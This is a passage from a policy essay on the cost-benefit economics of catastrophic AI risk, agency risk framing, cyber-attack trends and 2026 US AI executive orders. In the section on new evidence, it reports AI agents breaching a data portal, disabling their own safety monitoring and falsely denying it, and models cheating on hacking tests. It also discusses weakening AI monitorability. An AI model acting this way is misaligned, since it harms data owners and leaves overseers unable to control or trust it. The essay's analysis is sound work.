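William Nordhaus, who had built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He argued that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. He thought the second assumption led to absurd results. Society would have to spend almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything, and many risks, including asteroid strikes, carry such a chance. Governments do not behave like this, and few people think they should.

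Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer is useless to a finance minister who has to choose among several threats. Using the official value of a life avoids this problem because it caps the loss, at A$164 trillion in the worst case of the Australian example. Weitzman's practical point still holds, because even with the cap, whether the testing rule passes cost-benefit analysis depends on the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

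The comparison with climate change also has limits. Warming develops over decades, so governments can measure it and change course, which makes an early mistake less harmful. They might not be able to change course after losing control of an AI system, because loss of control, by definition, means that people could not readily regain control.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that took one possible catastrophe seriously would soon face calls to address others, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that governments should not assess them one at a time.

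Martin and Pindyck calculated how much of its consumption a society would permanently give up to remove each threat. If a safeguard is cheap, officials can safely consider it alone. But in their model, the benefits of several safeguards, measured in wellbeing, add together while the costs multiply, because each expensive safeguard leaves people poorer and makes the next sacrifice hurt more.

In a simple example, a society faces three identical threats. Removing any one of them is worth 20% of consumption and costs 15%, so each removal passes a cost-benefit test on its own. If extra consumption loses its value at a commonly assumed rate (μ = 2), removing one threat is as good, after costs, as a permanent 6.3% rise in everyone's consumption. Removing two is as good as an 8.4% rise, but removing all three is only as good as a 7.5% rise. The society should therefore remove two of the threats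 and live with the third, even though all three are equally dangerous.

Martin and Pindyck also found that facing other threats can make a society willing to pay more to remove any one of them. A country that may suffer a severe pandemic has more to lose from a financial collapse, because the collapse would hit people whom the pandemic had already made poor.

These interactions hardly affect compulsory testing, because it would cost A$1.16 billion a year, or about 0.04% of Australia's GDP. They would matter for a long worldwide halt to AI development, which could cost many times as much and would compete with other large sacrifices. A halt might also delay medicines or better ways to detect new diseases, and the analysis should count any deaths from these delays.

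### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, modelled the choice between growth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, each year of using advanced AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use AI and keeps the gains after stopping.

American estimates of the value of life imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. One year of AI adds 10% to consumption in every later year that people survive, but it carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. That risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption in each year, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead.

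As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption, and a year of life becomes worth more in comparison. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from the 10% growth, and society should stop taking the risk. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction | Consumption at the end |
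|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (μ = 1) | 40 | 33% | 55 times the starting level |
| Faster (μ = 2) | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times the starting level |

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are, they will accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. If even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today, they have little reason to gamble for it. In either case, society should not use AI at all if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%.

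Jones also considered AI that helps to cure disease. To someone alive today, dying in an AI disaster is no worse than dying of cancer. If AI halved the ordinary death rate, people could rationally accept a much higher chance of extinction, around a quarter. This result depends on giving no special weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turned from when to stop using AI to how much to spend on making it safer. He began with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In response, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP through lower economic activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a risk over a decade or so.

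A calculation using the value of a statistical life supports the same conclusion. At US$10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth US$100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is US$5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of output per person.

That is the most people should pay to remove the risk completely. Whether they should spend that much depends on how much the research they fund would reduce the risk. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes part of the risk, with diminishing returns. In most of the cases he tried, the best level of spending was above 1% of GDP a year, even if people cared only about those alive today. In Australia, 1% of GDP would be about A$27 billion, 23 times the cost of the testing rule in the earlier example.

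The two papers have the same weakness as the break-even calculation, since Jones had no data to measure either the danger or the effect of spending. But he stated his assumptions so that critics can change and test them. The Productivity Commission did this for the benefits of AI, and Jones's work shows that economists can do the same for the dangers.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary analysis

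Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. They argued that the case for this spending does not depend on longtermism, the view that the effects of today's actions on the distant future matter enormously. Voters who do not share that view may suspect that it does, because concern about extinction often comes with longtermism.

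"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, considers a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It assumes the package would cost at most US$400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With about 330 million Americans at risk, that would save about 330,000 lives on average, at about US$1.2 million each. American agencies value a life at more than US$10 million, so the package easily passes a cost-benefit test, even if the test counts only Americans alive today.

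The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weak point, because it is a judgement based on other people's estimates of the risks. If the true figure were a tenth as large, each life saved would cost US$12 million and the package would roughly break even. If it were a hundredth as large, the package's costs would clearly exceed its benefits.

Shulman and Thornley also thought their approach had a democratic advantage. If governments gave full weight to trillions of possible future people, they could justify almost any sacrifice by those alive now, and voters would reasonably refuse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what present citizens would pay for their own safety. But a bunker that let a few hundred survivors rebuild civilisation, which might matter greatly to a longtermist, would save too few present lives to justify its cost under that analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggested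 that governments could fund such projects to the extent that citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

### The planners' alternative

British emergency planners start by asking whether the country could cope with a disaster, rather than what preventing it is worth. For each risk in the National Risk Register, they describe a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they consider plausible. Departments, councils and hospitals then check whether they have the staff, supplies and legal powers to deal with it.

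The planners score the likelihood and the impact of each scenario from one to five. In the 2025 edition, a likelihood score of one meant a chance below 0.2%, and a score of five meant a chance above 25%. They assessed malicious acts over two years and other risks over five years. Scenarios with more than 1,000 deaths reached the top band for fatalities.

Scenario planning has practical advantages over a break-even test. A hospital can plan for two weeks without its computers without knowing whether a criminal gang, a faulty update or an escaped AI agent is the most likely cause, and it will not cancel its plans if an analyst halves an estimate of the risk. An exercise can also reveal problems that a formula would not, such as a telephone list stored only on the failed network.

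The method is much less useful for the most extreme risks. Planners remove highly implausible versions of a risk before they choose the reasonable worst case, so the scenarios that worry Weitzman may never be scored. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so the register's pandemic scenario, which has involved as many as 840,000 deaths, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,500 people. The bottom band for likelihood includes both a one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

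AI did not receive a score in the 2025 edition of the register, because the planners score only acute emergencies and classed AI as a chronic risk. The grid of scores also did not include loss of control over AI. AI can still affect the register indirectly, for example by raising the likelihood of a cyberattack on a water company, but a minister looking at the grid could not tell how much of that danger came from AI.

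In 2024, the inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 criticised similar planning. It found that officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with its effects instead of preventing the spread of disease. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Its criticism about prevention applies especially to AI, because the ability to respond is of little use in a disaster from which nobody recovers.

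### Is the method at fault, or its use?

Most of the omissions are choices, and officials could reverse them without abandoning cost-benefit analysis. The method did not require the Council of Economic Advisers to set aside the most powerful AI, or the Productivity Commission to publish a figure for gains and none for losses. British and American guidance already allows officials to publish a break-even probability. Freeman and Groom have shown that even the discount rate can be set so that the risk of disaster strengthens the case for protection.

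Cost-benefit analysis is easy to manipulate when the possible loss is enormous. A lobbyist seeking A$1.16 billion a year for almost any project can claim that it reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and no experiment could disprove the claim. If the government accepted fifty such claims, it would pay A$58 billion a year for projects that might all be useless. An opponent can defeat a good safeguard just as easily by claiming that it reduces the chance by only one in a million. Cost-benefit analysis normally protects the public from special pleading because outsiders can check the numbers, but this protection is weakest for the largest risks.

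Officials could reduce the guesswork by asking how AI might cause a catastrophe, as well as how likely one is. For example, a developer might find in testing that a model can copy itself to other computers, and could then delay its release. Independent specialists can estimate how often tests catch such faults by trying them on models in which researchers have planted faults. Officials would still have to guess how often a fault would lead to catastrophe, but that guess would be a smaller part of the calculation.

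The analysis would also need a sufficiently precise probability. The lowest band on the British intelligence scale, "remote chance", covers probabilities up to about 7,000 times the yearly reduction in risk that would justify the testing rule. An intelligence agency could accurately tell an economist at the Productivity Commission that there was a "remote chance" of extinction, but that answer would not be precise enough to show whether the rule was worthwhile.

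## Whether AI creates new risks or enlarges old ones

A cost-benefit analysis can weigh only the risks that officials include, and agencies differ widely over which AI risks to consider. The table rates how important seven risks are in each kind of agency's published documents. "Central" means that at least one agency of that kind gives the risk as a main reason for acting. "Mentioned" means that an agency names the risk but bases little of its argument on it. "Absent" means that the risk is not visibly part of the agencies' argument, even if the word appears somewhere in a long document.

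| Risk from AI | Productivity bodies and economic advisers | Competition regulators | Finance ministries and central banks | Intelligence and cyber agencies | Defence ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration | Absent | Central | Central | Absent | Central |
| Fraud and faked content | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
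| Cyberattack | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| Biological misuse | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Losing to China or another rival | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central |

Australia's Productivity Commission listed displaced workers as one reason its forecast might be too high, and the Council of Economic Advisers thought AI that acts more independently might destroy more jobs than earlier technologies did. Neither treated job loss as a main reason to act. Central banks leave job loss out of their warnings about financial stability, though they follow employment closely when they set interest rates.

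Agencies see different risks in concentration. Competition regulators fear high prices and excluded rivals, central banks fear that many banks will fail together if they share a supplier, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto. The Productivity Commission discussed concentration only when weighing the effects of European privacy law.

**Fraud and faked content.** The Productivity Commission discussed faked images, the Australian competition regulator covered scams among other topics, and Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve warned of trading programs that manipulate prices. The head of MI5 spoke of hostile states using AI to manipulate elections.

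Andrew Bailey called cyberattacks the most immediate concern for finance, and they are the main subject of what the NCSC publishes about AI. The rating for competition regulators depends on one American investigation of AI agents that hacked websites. The rating for defence reflects the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order requiring the Secretary of War to prioritise the cyber defence of his department's systems.

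**Biological misuse.** The Productivity Commission named biological attack once, in a list. MI5's head said terrorists were using AI for weapons research but did not say which weapons. American intelligence analysts discussed biological threats without connecting them to AI. A more generous reader would change the intelligence rating to "mentioned".

No agency made loss of control its main concern. It appears once in the Productivity Commission's list, near the end of the MI5 speech, and in the Bank of England's November report as a source of cyber and operational risk. American consumer regulators treated rogue agents as a matter of companies' duties to customers, and Pete Hegseth considered "imperfect alignment" less dangerous than delay.

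The Council of Economic Advisers warned against falling behind rivals in AI, and Scott Bessent described keeping the lead over China as part of his job. American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon both treat AI as a contest. Antitrust officials in Washington mentioned keeping America strong. Most of the "central" ratings for the risk of losing to a rival come from American documents.

The ratings of economic and security agencies partly overlap. Central bankers agree with cyber agencies about hacking, and White House economists agree with generals about rivals. Biological misuse and loss of control could kill the most people, but none of the five kinds of agency treats either as central. In Britain and the United States, the institutes that test frontier models do much of the work on these two risks.

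### Counting risks in policy documents

Ratings like these depend on judgement. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) took a more systematic approach, using fixed definitions to count how many of 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 covered each of 24 kinds of risk. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the coding after researchers had compared several models with human experts on six documents. A document counted as covering a risk in detail only if it described specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

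| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics, such as races that discourage caution | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
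| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 3% | 1 |

Federal officials and legislators wrote about fraud four times as often as about AI with conflicting goals. Concentrated power, the main worry of competition regulators, hardly appears. But the collection leaves out general laws, such as ordinary antitrust and fraud statutes, so a risk with a low count may still be regulated. Only 93 documents mention finance, compared with 415 for national security, even though the 272 experts in a related survey typically rated the financial sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. That count may also understate regulation, because banks already have to follow extensive rules that apply whether or not they use AI.

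Hung and colleagues sorted the documents by risk and by economic sector, not by the agency that issued them. Other researchers mostly compare countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) covers the strategies of 13 African countries, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares American and Chinese documents line by line. None of these studies compares ministries within one government, so contrasting economic and security agencies still requires a close reading of their documents.

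Researchers could fill this gap with an existing method. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and, separately, what response the speaker wanted. The coder saw the speech but not the speaker's party. A study of ministries could likewise hide the publisher's name, to keep coders from expecting alarm from a security agency or optimism from an economic one.

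Coding documents by how they frame AI risks would be difficult. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), two AI models classified 883 policy documents and disagreed mainly over whether a document concerned safety or national security. One reason is that hacking, such as an attack on a power station, could reasonably count as either.

### The evidence that AI enlarges old risks

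The Productivity Commission argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new. If so, governments may only need to enforce existing law better and amend a few clauses. But if AI creates new kinds of danger, there may be no law that covers them and no regulator responsible for looking for them.

Cyberattacks are the best test so far, because people have been recording them for decades. In November 2026 the NCSC described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack with little supervision. Security professionals had built such tools to test their clients' defences. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) says the NCSC had been seeing these attacks since September. The agents search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run.

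But the NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The AI agents took minutes to find things like forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier framework.

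This strongly supports the Commission's position. The crime was already illegal, the victims already had a duty to protect their data, and the remedy was advice the NCSC had been giving for years. The support is more persuasive because it comes from a cyber agency, which might have gained money and influence by calling the threat unprecedented.

The number of known software flaws has also grown sharply, while the share that attackers exploit has stayed about the same. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, and found that the share exploited remained at about 1.4%. In October, Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in one monthly release, compared with an average of about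 100 before June. Attackers had exploited one of them, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026).

When researchers find a flaw before attackers do, the software's maker can repair it, so a surge in discoveries may eventually leave software safer. Analysts at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

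However, if the share of flaws that were exploited held at 1.4% while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400. A hospital has to defend itself against every exploited flaw in its software, regardless of how many others go unused. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's researchers found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Talos found a smaller increase in exploitation, with additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rising by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%.

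The counts of published and exploited flaws disagree partly because they measure different things. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both, deliberately does not calculate a ratio between them. More organisations can now register flaws, so the published total would have grown even if software had not changed. Official lists of exploited flaws can also miss real attacks. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported that attackers began using five newly published flaws within 24 hours, but none appeared on the American government's list of exploited flaws.

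The 1.4% figure also counts flaws, not victims. An exploited flaw adds one to the total whether it lets attackers into one dentist's office or ten thousand companies.

### The evidence of something new

AI that helps a criminal break into a system enlarges an old risk, but AI that breaks in without being asked to by its owner is harder to fit into an existing category. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. OpenAI then described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested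 that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Nineteen cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI's agents carry out a vast number of tasks and the company chose what to investigate and publish. A cluster in May and June might mean that those models were worse, or that staff looked harder. Tests avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the tasks and watch every attempt. In July the AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a set of hacking exercises. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

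Someone who thinks the risk is old could compare these agents to bad employees. In 1995 Barings Bank collapsed after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid losses of more than £800 million from his managers. Courts and regulators dealt with the case by sending Leeson to prison and tightening the rules on separating traders from the staff who check their records. Companies are already responsible for much of what their employees do at work, and courts could extend that principle to software.

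The comparison works well for deciding who should pay for the damage, but it is less helpful for criminal law. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is a crime only if someone intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. If a company asks an agent to collect some statistics and the agent breaks into a portal to get them, there may be no such person. The American order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritise anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which also assumes a human culprit. The gap in the law is only partial, because the victim could still sue the company for negligence, and the Productivity Commission's reviewers could find it by their own method.

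The comparison also depends on investigators being able to find out what happened. Leeson left records that auditors could read. With an AI agent, developers often rely on a monitor, usually a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute predicted that this kind of oversight would become less reliable unless developers intervened, and it then tracked the problem in pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow AI agents to be monitored were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The paper also mentioned an incident during the institute's own testing.

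This finding matters more to the dispute than any single case of misbehaviour because existing law assumes that a court can establish who did what and whether they took reasonable care. If a developer cannot reconstruct why its agent disabled a safeguard, neither the developer nor a victim can easily show whether the developer was careful. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that this is why AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Weaker monitoring is not itself a disaster, though, and developers still have other defences, such as limiting which files and networks an agent can reach.

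### When speed and scale change the regulator's job

For a regulator, a larger risk may be equivalent to a new one, because rules are based on assumptions about how fast harm arrives and how much of it there will be. Both sides, however, tend to treat "new" and "larger" as opposites.

Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for basic security, gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. That was reasonable when attackers usually took weeks to exploit a new flaw, but 71% of exploitation now starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). A company that installs each fix on day 13 follows the rule but remains exposed during the week when most exploitation starts. The type of attack is old, but the rule no longer protects against it as officials intended.

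Scale can defeat enforcement in a similar way. Suppose a fraud squad can solve 500 cases a year. If criminals commit 1,000 frauds, each has a 50% chance of being solved. If AI lets them commit 10,000, the chance falls to 5%. Suppose also that a typical fraud earns £2,000, and that being caught costs the criminal the equivalent of £10,000. At a 50% risk the criminal loses £3,000 per fraud on average, but at 5% he gains £1,500, so fraud becomes profitable without any change in the law or in how hard the detectives work.

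More detectives or better software might restore the deterrent, so the example does not prove that governments need an AI law, but it does mean that "the law already covers this" is an incomplete answer. A gap analysis should also test whether the regulator could still enforce the law if there were ten times as many cases, or if each one happened in an hour instead of a month.

On 1 December, a week after describing the attacks as familiar, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute had designed the network with the NCSC, following many good security practices and planting no flaw for the models to find. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), by KBY Technologies, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, at a median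 cost of US$168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

The test had limits. No security team was defending the network, the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and an error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and asked them to install fixes within hours.

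The two NCSC findings are compatible. In November the agency described attacks on neglected systems by people using cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI, whereas in the December test two of the best available models broke into a well-protected network. Open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. Its advice in December was still to remove unnecessary internet connections, replace old systems and keep backups, but the deadline had shrunk from days to hours, which many organisations cannot meet with their present staff.

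Governments have passed new laws before for old risks that had grown. Horses and carts killed people long before cars did, and the law of negligence applied to both. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 still introduced vehicle registration and driving licences, partly so that the authorities could trace a fast car and its driver after an accident. Whether a risk is new in kind is therefore a weaker guide to whether it needs a new law than either side supposes, especially as existing law can deal with some new dangers.

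### Who has to prove what

Much of the argument about whether AI's risks are new is about who should have the burden of proof. The Productivity Commission wants anyone who proposes an AI law to show first that existing law leaves a gap. Supporters of testing before release want developers to show that a model is safe before they sell it. When nobody can prove much, whoever has the burden loses, so the choice of who has it may matter more than the evidence.

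Existing law sometimes puts the burden of proof on the company and sometimes on the regulator, and novelty does not decide which. A company with a new blood pressure drug has to prove that the drug works and is acceptably safe, even if doctors have prescribed similar drugs for decades. A company with a new kind of kitchen gadget can generally sell it without government approval, and a regulator who wants to remove it from sale has to show that it is dangerous. Legislators treat medicines more strictly because mistakes can kill many people before anyone notices, and because the manufacturer is best placed to run the trials.

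Both reasons apply to frontier models, at least in part. Developers know far more than regulators about what their agents have done, and the public learned of OpenAI's 19 cases because the company disclosed them. A mistake might also be impossible to reverse once a developer publishes a model's weights. These are good reasons to ask developers for more proof than the maker of a kitchen gadget provides.

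The Productivity Commission's best reply is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. A drug company tests a medicine for one disease, but people use a language model to write poems, diagnose rashes and run factories. If the law required such proof, a regulator could refuse every model, and only the richest companies could afford to apply. Meanwhile, people would go without any benefits the delayed models might have brought.

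Legislators could instead divide the burden of proof. A developer might have to prove a few specific things, such as that it can shut down its own agents and reconstruct what they did, while the government would still have to justify any wider restriction. The developer would not have to predict every use, and its duty would cover the failures that make existing law hardest to apply. But that duty would do little about outsiders who misuse a published model.

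If attackers began to succeed regularly against organisations that followed good security practice, people who think AI mainly enlarges old risks would have reason to change their minds. They could no longer rely on the NCSC's claim that such practice prevents nearly everything. A serious incident for which no court could hold anyone responsible would also count against their view, as would an AI agent that kept running after its owner tried to stop it. The share of flaws that attackers exploit is a poor test, because it can stay level while the damage multiplies.

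People who think the risks are new should become less worried if newer models proved easier to monitor, if ordinary limits on an agent's access stopped the misbehaviour, or if courts handled the first lawsuits over rogue agents without much difficulty. For the published incidents to help either side, OpenAI and its competitors would need to report both how many tasks their agents carried out and how many went wrong, because nineteen failures in a million tasks would call for very different laws than nineteen in a billion.

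## Which view prevailed in the United States

American policy on frontier models reversed twice in three years. President Biden began federal oversight of them with an order in October 2023. President Trump repealed that order in January 2025, then signed his own in June 2026, which restored part of Biden's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much to bring about the second reversal. His allies complained that the White House official responsible for cyber security was too slow.

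### Growth and rivalry, 2023 to early 2026

Biden's Executive Order 14110 made companies that trained the largest models share the results of certain safety tests with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the law Pete Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, but the institute had little money. A 2024 newspaper investigation found that its parent agency was short of staff in key technical areas and that many of the agency's buildings were substandard (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

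Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's director left soon afterwards, and officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put deregulation first and directed CAISI to examine Chinese models. The goals of economic growth and beating China supported the same policy, since anyone who wanted to beat China could argue that American companies should build AI as fast as possible.

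The White House still held this view on 20 March 2026, when it proposed a national policy framework for Congress to enact. The proposal would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

### How Mythos changed minds

The next month Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, and Bessent and Jerome Powell called in the heads of the big banks. Officials who had dismissed earlier warnings about AI took this one seriously, probably because they could accept that a hacking tool could break into a bank's computers without believing that AI might escape human control or accepting anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Goldman noted that the new push for testing had less to do with ethics or existential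 danger, which had concerned the Biden administration, than with immediate threats to national security.

Because of Mythos, Bessent came to believe both that AI was dangerous and that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race. At the April event where he praised the model, he warned, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

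The government was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude, which made cooperation awkward. Bessent took his worries about the financial system to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy. She was receptive and helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth.

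The opponents of regulation were also losing people. David Sacks, a technology investor who had served as Trump's AI czar, no longer worked on AI day to day, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, took over much of their work, including the effort to override state laws.

### Rival plans and a cancelled signing

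By early May, several parts of the government had their own plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes three. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their release. The White House cyber office was drafting rules under which the Pentagon would test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, which would test their models, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

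The strictest proposal came from an economist, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council. He told Fox Business on 6 May that developers should release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". His proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, as the FDA does on drugmakers when it approves medicines. Productivity economists usually resist such a requirement.

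Bessent clashed with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy across the government, over the drafting of an executive order. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. They also disagreed about who was responsible for what. Axios reported that by June, Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

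These accounts come from anonymous officials, and a White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. In a dispute over authority, each side's allies have a reason to describe the other side as slow or meddling. But reporters at different outlets heard much the same account a month apart, and the order Trump eventually signed gave the Treasury an unusually large role.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off the same day (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed the decision to lobbying and noted that much of Trump's own political movement favoured regulation.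 The order had been delayed before, and Bessent had already been complaining in private about the slow pace before Trump called it off.

Twelve days later Trump signed a similar order. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* says the text closely matched a leaked copy of the order he had refused to sign, except that it gave the government 30 days instead of 90 to examine a new model. It calls this a fairly major win for the officials who worried about safety. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that on 3 June Bessent told Senator Mark Warner that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and denied that the administration had scaled it back. If the leaked draft was genuine, his denial is hard to accept, because the signed order cut the government's testing time by two-thirds.

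### What Executive Order 14409 does

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. The deadlines in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

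| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| Issue binding instructions to protect civilian federal systems | CISA, consulting the White House | 2 July |
| Develop classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | 1 August |
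| Design a voluntary review of models before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | Attorney General | None |

The clearinghouse is meant to keep software maintainers from being overwhelmed by reports of flaws, a problem that AI has made much worse. Suppose six companies use AI to scan the same free software library and each reports the same 300 suspected flaws. The library's two volunteer maintainers receive 1,800 reports, many of them false alarms, and cannot tell which flaws to fix first. A clearinghouse can divide the scanning among the companies, check which flaws are real, send the maintainers one list in order of urgency, and help distribute the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.

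Putting a finance ministry in charge of the clearinghouse is odd when CISA already exists to do similar work, but it makes more sense as a response to the banks' warning about payment systems. The Congressional Research Service noted as weaknesses that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that a government database of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would be an attractive target for thieves.

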